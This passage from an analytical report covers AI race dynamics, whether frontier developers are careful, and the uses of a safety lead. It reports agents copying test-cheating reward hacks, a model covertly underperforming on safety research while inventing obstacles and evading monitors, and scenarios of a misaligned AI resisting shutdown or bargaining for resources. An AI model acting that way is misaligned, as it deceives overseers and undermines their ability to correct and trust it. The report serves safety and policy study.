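Defenders would have to read a misaligned system's code and messages, and might sometimes work alongside it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads through this kind of contact. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

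In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

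Some of that gap may come from differences between the problems, since neighbours working on one that was easier to cheat on would both cheat more often even without influencing each other. But in other experiments, Vaid changed only what agents could see and still found large effects.

The planted honest agents outnumbered the planted cheater 64 to 1, but their numbers alone didn't stop the cheating. When they posted warnings, 12% of the other agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In a separate experiment, warnings worked less well once the record showed the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

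There are also reasons to think aligned defenders would do better. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. (Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so this result may depend on the setting.) When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. These agents had also all faced a test they couldn't pass honestly, which gave them a reason to copy cheats. A defender inspecting someone else's code wouldn't usually have that reason.

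In the July attack on Hugging Face, bad behaviour spread between agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. But agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to recruit. Developers could reduce the risk of bad behaviour spreading to defenders by using models from several companies and keeping the attackers' work out of any memory the defenders share.

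### Could the two sides make a deal?

Aligned and misaligned systems might also bargain instead of fighting. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario with two endings, includes such a bargain in its slowdown ending. The leading American company, OpenBrain, discovers that its best model is misaligned, shuts it down and builds safer ones. China's leading system remains misaligned and makes a deal with the American side, betraying the Chinese government in exchange for a share of future resources.

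Such a deal can make sense for both sides because fighting is wasteful. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide, a misaligned system would win a fight 10% of the time, and the fight would destroy 30 units, leaving 70 for the winner. On average, the system would get 7 units from fighting and the people opposing it would get 63. Both would do better if they agreed that the system would get 15 units and people would get 85.

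It is harder to make either side keep its promise. If the aligned side is growing faster, the misaligned system can't be sure people will still honor the deal once it is too weak to force them to. People can't easily check whether the system has kept hidden copies, or whether it was ever strong enough to justify giving it 15 units. Making such a deal with one system could also encourage others to make threats, and seven deals of that size would use up everything.

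The laggard may lose the most. In the scenario, China's leaders think the system works for them until it betrays them. A developer that took this possibility seriously would have a selfish reason to align its system, whatever it thought about the danger to others.

The team behind the scenario doesn't present this ending as a plan. *AI 202X* quotes them as saying that they don't endorse many of the actions in it and that its assumptions about alignment are optimistic. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same team, explores what could happen if the misaligned model resisted being shut down. It also gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only one month behind. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the capacity for running agents increases by only about 14% in a month.

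The team now recommends avoiding such a contest. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the team's proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. Under the agreement, superintelligence would arrive in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment.

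## Which developers count as careful, and who decides?

Protecting a careful developer's lead makes sense only if that developer is in fact careful. If the leader's system is misaligned, a longer lead gives that system more time without an equally capable rival. Most frontier developers describe themselves as responsible, so outsiders need evidence that a careless company would find hard to fake.

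Outsiders can at least partly observe five kinds of behaviour: keeping promises that have become burdensome, admitting failures, allowing outside checks, delaying releases and protecting staff who object. Publishing a safety policy is too easy to show that a developer is careful. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 12 companies that have one.

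### Why developers overrate themselves

Karnofsky has warned that each developer tends to think its own systems are safer than its rivals'. Staff see their own company's precautions every day, but see a rival's mainly when they fail. People who distrust their employer often leave, so those who stay are more trusting. Staff who own equity also have a financial reason to think their company is careful. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in equity, or about $44 million each on average.

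This bias can raise the danger even if everyone is sincere. Suppose two developers each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if they win, but each believes its own figure is 10% and its rival's is 30%. Each would then accept shortcuts that add 10 percentage points to its own risk, because it would still expect to be safer than its rival. Both would think they were making a catastrophe less likely, but the real risk would rise from 20% to 30% whoever wins.

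### A promise that became expensive

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. A footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level without equivalent ones.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", leaving careful companies unable to carry on their research into safety. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

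Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. Governments had done less than it hoped. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the security that the old policy seemed to require. RAND, a research institute, says nobody can yet reliably protect a model's weights from the most capable state attackers.

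In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the change, which he led. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and says they were never meant to get responsible developers to slow down alone. He also thinks the old promise was making Anthropic's risk assessments less honest. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop, so they felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't believe they made unreasonable calls, but Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross those thresholds within two years.

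Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to agree with most of it. They would rather a company were honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund also point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began by committing to strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did less. It now begins with weaker commitments and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

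Other critics care more about what Anthropic let people believe than about the merits of the change. One commenter on Karnofsky's post says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He also says they dismissed his warning that protecting model weights from governments was unachievable. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

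Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the promise ever required it to, which is more honest than breaking it later. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company may withdraw as the time to keep it approaches, even if withdrawing it is sensible. Anthropic did keep a less demanding promise in May 2025, when it turned on stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse without being sure that its models needed them.

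Other developers do no better on this test. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI never gave its superalignment team the computing power it had pledged. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, and Zhipu had published nothing.

### Could the argument ever tell a developer to stop?

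If a less careful rival is always close behind, a developer can always give "someone worse would carry on" as a reason to continue. An appendix to Anthropic's policy lists the cases in which the company makes promises that depend on its rivals. These cases mostly concern models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
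|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
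| A rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The list doesn't cover the case where a careless rival is close behind. In that case Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but doesn't promise one. The second promise is also easy to avoid, because it no longer applies if even one rival is careless. If each of five rivals has a 90% chance of being careful, there is only a 59% chance that all five are careful, and Anthropic would need strong evidence about each one.

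The argument for carrying on has a limit, though, if the careful developer's own system could also cause a catastrophe. Suppose a rival will build its system anyway, with a 30% chance of catastrophe, and the careful developer's system would add an independent 10% chance. If both go ahead, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. To justify continuing on safety grounds, the careful developer must use its position to make the rival safer, for example by sharing methods or winning better laws. Just to break even, it would have to cut the rival's risk from 30% to about 22%, or to 12.5% if its own risk were 20%. If its own risk were above 30%, it should stop, because the total risk would be higher than the rival's original 30% even if it made the rival perfectly safe.

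Anthropic has published no such limit. Karnofsky thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document that he may adapt for publication. He doesn't want to commit to them in advance, because so much depends on politics and on what evidence would persuade people. In the climate of early 2026, he expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money. These are fair reasons not to fix an exact trigger, but weaker reasons to keep the criteria private, since Anthropic could publish them without promising to follow them, as it already does with its safety goals.

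The policy does make the argument harder to use without scrutiny. If comparisons with rivals play a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its oversight trust must approve the risk report. The report must also describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was arguing that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

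### Admitting a failure that outsiders couldn't see

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on safety research without telling anyone. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes how staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to improve capabilities. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI called the tasks safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI called them capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

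The drop accompanied ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Instead, the model hid its poor work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, because outsiders would have struggled to discover it. xAI deserves less credit for apologising in July 2025 after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler, because the posts were public and users had already shared them widely.

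Counting admitted failures would be a poor way to rank developers. Suppose two companies' models each have ten hidden faults. One company searches hard, finds eight and publishes them all, while the other searches briefly, finds one and publishes it. The second company appears safer, but its model still has nine unknown faults, compared with two in the first company's model.

So disclosure is good evidence that a developer is looking for problems and is fairly honest about them, but much weaker evidence that it can fix them. OpenAI admitted a failure, but that failure is a reason to doubt that it could safely use a long lead, especially if it planned to have its models do the safety research.

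### Who gets to look?

Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The oversight trust can also ask for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms. Karnofsky concedes that the threshold should ideally be lower. He worries that a reviewer could treat Anthropic unfairly and that the company would be unable to reveal the private details it needed to respond. Williams and Freund say Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" until reviews become routine.

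OpenAI let outside investigators in after the attack on Hugging Face, but on terms it set. Meta was one of the four developers that took part in METR's assessment of rogue deployments, but neither xAI nor any Chinese company did.

Z.ai does surprisingly well on openness to outside testing, because GLM-5.3's weights are public and outsiders could find the model's cheating and weak safeguards without asking permission. But the weights don't show how Z.ai monitors its own agents or what it noticed in training. An open-weight developer also has more reason than others to finish testing before a release, since it can't withdraw the model afterwards.

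### Holding a model back

A delay is a convincing sign of care when the developer could have gone ahead and gives something up by waiting. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 qualifies, though it was short. Anthropic saw no need to slow down then, and it may have been right, but nobody outside the company could check. Anthropic had earlier given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders, giving up sales to everyone else.

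Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI apparently want more caution. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests have shown that they are hard to contain or control. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

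Anthropic is right about that. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If a company delays a launch but keeps using the model for its own research, the delay protects its customers more than the public.

Axios relied on at least 24 anonymous sources at companies with thousands of employees, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But these sources know more about the models than any outsider does. If they are right, the two leading developers don't meet the first condition for being a careful developer, which is having the means to align their systems, however much they are willing to give up to do it.

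### What happens to people who object

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it.

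Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A careful developer has real secrets, including some that would help attackers, and must be able to discipline people who leak them. But a dismissal can deter others from speaking up even when it is justified. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI could have made its account more credible by letting an independent person examine the evidence and publish a conclusion.

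Anthropic's written rules on raising concerns are fairly strong. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, to more than one possible recipient, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. However, how a company treats a real objector is better evidence than its rules. In July 2026, citing secrecy and its growth, Anthropic reduced the number of people who must see its risk reports in full from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200, which could be as few as 4% of its employees. Other cleared staff still get a version with minimal cuts.

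The test barely applies to companies with almost no safety staff, such as xAI and DeepSeek. Such a company may never have a public dispute with its safety researchers, but that would not show that it is careful.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

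The signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several prominent AI safety researchers. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, signed too. They presumably don't think Anthropic is moving too fast. Some signatories, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have ties to competitors. So the signatures show broad distrust of Anthropic, but no shared standard of care. The statement describes Anthropic's rivals as racing too, and doesn't rank Anthropic below them. It singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as the safe one.

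The charge about weaker pledges is largely accurate, but the statement's word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length. The charge about lobbying is harder to judge. In October, after someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put its existing proposals into legal language and left out some things it wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and argues that the terms were bad even as a compromise.

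At the share listing on 19 November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He was addressing fears about shareholder pressure, not replying to the statement. NPR quotes Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who expects that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will apply pressure. Taken literally, Amodei's promise goes further than the company's written policy, which makes no such commitment when a careless rival is close. Anthropic could add the promise to the policy if it meant it.

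### Who should judge?

Anthropic thinks that third parties should decide which frontier developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Governments could do this, but they have interests besides safety. The US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use. A government that wants fewer such limits might judge the most obliging developer to be the most careful.

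*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for a law on frontier AI. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one principle is to place outside evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's. These evaluators could see monitoring records and internal models, which no published policy reveals. They would also need the right to publish their findings, and staff would need the right to talk to them without fear of losing their jobs.

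## What can a careful developer do with its lead?

Even if outside evaluators agreed that the leading developer was careful, its lead would make the world safer only if the developer used some of that lead for something other than building its next model. A developer that is six months ahead and starts each new model as soon as it finishes the last one is only staying ahead. Each month it spends on other work brings its rivals a month closer.

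### Three uses of a lead

Most obviously, a developer can use its lead to do more alignment work before the next step, such as auditing a model for longer and retraining it if necessary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that much safety research depends on being free to hold back. A test that shows a model to be dangerous is of little use if the developer can't stop. Existing tests also cover only a limited range of capabilities, so a developer that keeps racing will soon have models with capabilities they don't cover.

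A lead also gives the developer time to defend others. Its aligned systems can find and repair flaws in hospital or bank software before a laggard's system exists to exploit them. The developer can also give away its alignment methods, although laggards will probably ignore any that take months to apply.

Finally, the developer can push for rules. It can offer to slow down if others do, or show governments what its model can do before other developers have one like it. Its offer to slow down is worth more than a trailing developer's because it has more to give up. A commenter on *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a plan for a responsible developer, guessed a 15% chance that other important players would listen if the leading company shut down and explained why. He expected them to ignore a company that was behind.

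These uses compete for the same time. A developer that spends four months of a six-month lead on its own audits has two months left to prepare everyone else.

### Ten years, two years or a few months

How much the developer can do depends on how much time it has. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations, which differ mainly in how much governments and companies are willing to do.

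| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | How they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety research and a slow, controlled rise in AI capability |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading company, from its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Alignment work, then a quick and possibly rough handover of research to AI |
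| D | A small team inside a company that has little interest | Little | Getting what safety research it can from AI with limited computing |
| E | Nobody | Almost none | Trying to persuade people to care |

His estimate of the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Time can't explain the whole difference, because a world that agrees to wait ten years would presumably also spend more on safety and enforce better rules. Greenblatt nevertheless recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where staff and leaders at AI companies matter most. (The AI Futures Project has since called its own proposal Plan A too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes that one as a wish list rather than a prediction.)

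The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public ones, which would put a leading company near the short end of Plan C. But the time a company has for safety work depends on its lead over the closest developer that would skip alignment, which may not be the developer in second place. Suppose a company is one month ahead of a careful rival and six months ahead of a careless one. It could spend almost six months on safety before the careless developer caught up, if it were willing to let the careful rival take first place after one month.

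### When to spend it

*Planning for extreme AI risks* recommends that a responsible developer save its lead for later. At first it would build more capable models about as fast as it could, giving up no more than about 5% of its speed for safety. It would spend most of its safety budget on preparation, such as better security and learning how to get good safety research out of AI. It would seriously consider slowing down only once AI had made its research at least three times as fast. It could then hand the research over to AI as capable and trustworthy as its staff, slow down alone and let others overtake it, or join its rivals in a long pause, which is the plan's preferred outcome.

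A developer might wait because AI could make the later months far more productive. If AI speeds up safety research tenfold, eight months of research would equal more than six years at today's pace. Researchers could also study the dangerous systems themselves instead of guessing what they will be like.

That only works if the research is sound. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety tasks and did not disclose this. A developer that got ten times as much research from such a model might be no safer. The developer also shouldn't use up its entire lead before handing research over to AI, which will need time to align its own successors.

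A more basic problem with "race now, slow down later" is that a careless developer would do the same until the time came to slow down. By then, the careful developer might have more investors to satisfy and more revenue to lose. The plan is much more believable if somebody outside the company can make the company slow down.

### Where the lead comes from

Leads of the same length can differ greatly in value. Suppose a careful developer and a laggard would both reach a dangerous level of capability in month 24. If the careful developer speeds up and reaches that level in month 18, it has a six-month lead, but the laggard still gets there in month 24. If something instead delays the laggard until month 30, the lead is also six months, but everyone has six more months to do alignment research, build defences and pass laws.

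When the leader speeds up, its success also shows rivals which methods work and may persuade them to invest more, so part of the new lead soon disappears. Slowing the laggard is therefore usually better than speeding up the leader, if the leader uses the extra time.

Slowing all developers together also adds time, but chips could pile up during the slowdown. When it ended, developers could use them all at once and rush through the most dangerous stage. An extra month during that stage would probably be more useful than an extra month now.

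### Why racing developers don't take another month

Developers in a race could all slow down and be safer, but each has a reason not to. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how strong that reason is. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical developers each choose a research share, the fraction of their computing power used to make models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety, and the rest serves customers.

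The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet. A catastrophe at any one developer ruins them all. The hazard rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge grows. In the baseline, a year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

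The developers also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves the odds of winning it. A developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance, compared with a third if all three are level.

Consider what one more month of delay does for one of N developers. Let V be the amount by which H would fall if all of them took the extra month. Each is responsible for 1/N of the hazard, so a single developer's delay reduces H by only V/N. The delay costs that developer r, because its rewards come a month later, and κ(N − 1)π/N, because its chance of winning the prize falls. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. The developer accepts the month only if

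V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which simplifies to V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

In the baseline, V increases with the developers' speed, so they keep speeding up until V reaches the right-hand side. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% and π at one half. With three developers, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

A common rule delays every developer, so nobody's chance of winning falls, and the developers together get the full benefit of V instead of a third of it. They should accept another month of delay whenever V is at least r, or 0.25%. A racing developer will wait only if the safety gain is at least 33 times as large.

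In the baseline, three racing developers put half their computing into research, get through the takeoff period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the rule that is best for them as a group, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

These risk figures are a scenario's inputs or follow from them, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that racing developers would behave that way. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

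The common rule is also extremely strict. It cuts the research share to 0.06%, close to a halt, and progress continues only because computing doubles every six months. After 69 months, computing would have grown nearly 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it would be about 3.5 times what the racing developers began with for research. It is doubtful that investors would keep paying for so many chips. A milder rule that could delay the end of the period by at most a year would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

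### One careful developer among three

A single developer that slows down achieves much less than a rule. Gan calculates what happens if one of the three cuts its research share and the other two respond:

| Research share of the developer that slows | Research share its rivals then choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if a rule held all three to that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
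| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One developer's restraint achieves only 27% to 30% of the benefit of the rule, and most of that comes from its own systems becoming safer. If the rivals in the last row had stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61%, so their slowing down accounts for only about 4 points of the 18-point reduction.

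The developers in this model are all equally careful, so it has to be adapted to describe a world with laggards. Suppose the leader is responsible for only 10% of the total hazard, because it already aligns its systems well. If it removed all of that 10% and its rivals carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 71%. If it were responsible for a third of the hazard and removed all of that, the chance would fall to about 60%. The more careful the leader already is, the less it achieves by slowing itself down, and the more it has to use its lead to change what others do.

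The model is too pessimistic about a careful leader in some ways. It assumes that any computing a developer takes away from research goes to its customers, whereas a careful developer could use it for alignment. It also leaves out any help developers might give one another. If a leader found a way to make everyone's safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% with developers racing at the same speed as before. But they would race faster in response, which would raise it to 66% and undo about a quarter of the gain.

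Gan also finds that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and the race would slow to the pace of the common rule. Immediate publication is almost the opposite of protecting a lead, and it wouldn't suit a world with laggards, because they would get the capability at once and might still skip the alignment.

### Giving up a lead to end the race

A leader may be able to secure restraint by letting its rival catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed, and a catastrophe becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety.

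If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, they can settle into what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, where the leader slows down or pauses while the follower catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. If the leader slows down while its rival is determined to race, it only loses its lead.

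Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, and a firm's new models stay secret for six months. A firm that cheats can then gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, pacing works only if the secrecy is short enough, but when the danger is very high, pacing can work however long the secrecy lasts, because racing is too risky even for a firm that would cheat.

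So a careful leader that wants a deal has a reason to show others what its internal models can do, even though secrecy helps it stay ahead. Outside evaluators could help by reporting how capable a model is without revealing how the developer built it.

But in this model, both firms benefit equally from progress in safety. A laggard that can't or won't align its systems doesn't benefit as much, and letting it catch up would put a dangerous system at the frontier. Before allowing that, the leader would need good evidence that the laggard would use what it learned about safety.

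### Keeping chips from laggards

Governments can lengthen a lead by making it harder for laggards to get advanced chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes, and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the government was trying to stop smuggling and the use of overseas data centres to get around earlier limits.

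The rule is only a few weeks old, too recent to have affected any model. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that tighter access to chips, combined with limits on copying, could widen the gap between leading American and Chinese models through 2027. Chinese analysts told Global Times that the controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing, and that demand for affordable AI services in China could speed up the move to domestic chips. If they are right, the controls would help preserve the lead now but become less effective later, possibly just when the lead matters most.

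Chip controls could also make a laggard less careful. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for safety, and controls then cut its total to 80,000. If it reduced everything in proportion, it would have 8,000 chips left for safety, and its other work would lose 20% of its chips. If it dropped safety altogether, its other work would lose only 11%. The controls would then still slow the laggard down, but the system it eventually built would be more dangerous.

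There is little evidence on how laggards respond. The experiment with 338 players only weakly suggested that falling behind makes people less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that is far enough behind has no reason to cut safety, because winning that way would be too dangerous. This assumes the team believes in the danger. If a laggard dismisses the danger, chip controls would help mainly by delaying that laggard.

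### Protecting the weights

A careful developer could lose its lead overnight if a laggard stole its model weights. The laggard would have the same capability without years of research, and could remove the safeguards. Protecting the weights doesn't slow the laggard's own research or take away its chips, so it gives the laggard little new reason to cut corners on safety. Protection also makes it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself out of the developer's data centre.

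Security takes a long time to build. *Planning for extreme AI risks* ranks it among the measures that most need early preparation, partly because developers would need government agencies with advanced hacking methods to test their defences. Even protection that the most capable states can defeat is worthwhile, since it can stop criminals and slow theft by states. But a developer that plans to spend a year's lead on safety may lose that lead early if a determined government can steal its weights.

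### Limits on copying from outputs

A laggard can also copy a model without stealing it, by training its own model on the original's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and concludes that such copying is at the core of their strategy and significantly reduces their costs and development time.

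If less careful developers depend on copying the leader's models, a careful leader can slow down more than it might think. The others could catch up while it paused, but they would struggle to get far ahead without a better model to copy. This would weaken the objection that less careful developers would simply carry on. It's hard to know how far to trust the premise, since American agencies and companies both have an interest in stressing how much Chinese developers rely on American models.

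Developers have begun to restrict copying. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have reduced the data that copiers collect by about 90% to 99%. That would cut the 16 million exchanges to between 160,000 and 1.6 million, which may be enough if the copier chooses them well. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about three weeks after Anthropic's October announcement and was only about two months behind, but Moonshot could have gathered its data long before the announcement.

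ByteDance provides some evidence that developers progress more slowly when they don't copy rival models. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from copying rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. The ban was one company's choice, and it doesn't show how a company would respond if someone else stopped it from copying.

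The effect on safety is less clear. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so less copying would mean fewer capable models without them. But copying can transfer some good behaviour along with ability. A laggard that loses access to this data may also move staff and chips from safety to the research needed to replace it. Leaders could reduce that problem by giving away their alignment data and tests while blocking the copying of capabilities.

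All these limits can make bargaining harder. Martindale reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. The November chip rule came out just as Trump was leaving for talks with Xi in China, but the two leaders still discussed AI. Still, a country that believes the limits are meant to keep it permanently behind has little reason to promise to slow down.

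## When is protecting a careful lead worth the power it concentrates?

Chip controls, tighter security and limits on copying hold back laggards, but also anyone who might need to stop the leader. A developer whose AI could contain every careless rival could probably use the same AI against a court, a parliament or an army. The case for protecting its lead therefore depends on how much danger the lead removes and how much harm the leader's power could do.

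### The case for a single leader

A developer with no close rival can take as long as it needs to align a system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument for the United States in 2024, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the country could use part of its lead to work on alignment at the most dangerous stage. According to Rendall and colleagues, he expected the US government to use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

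A single leader might also be easier to oversee. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards monopoly anyway, because models are expensive to train but cheap to serve to each extra customer. They add that a dominant company may give more weight to accidents and misuse because it faces less pressure to hurry. Regulators could treat such a company like a public utility and set standards for safety, reliability and price.

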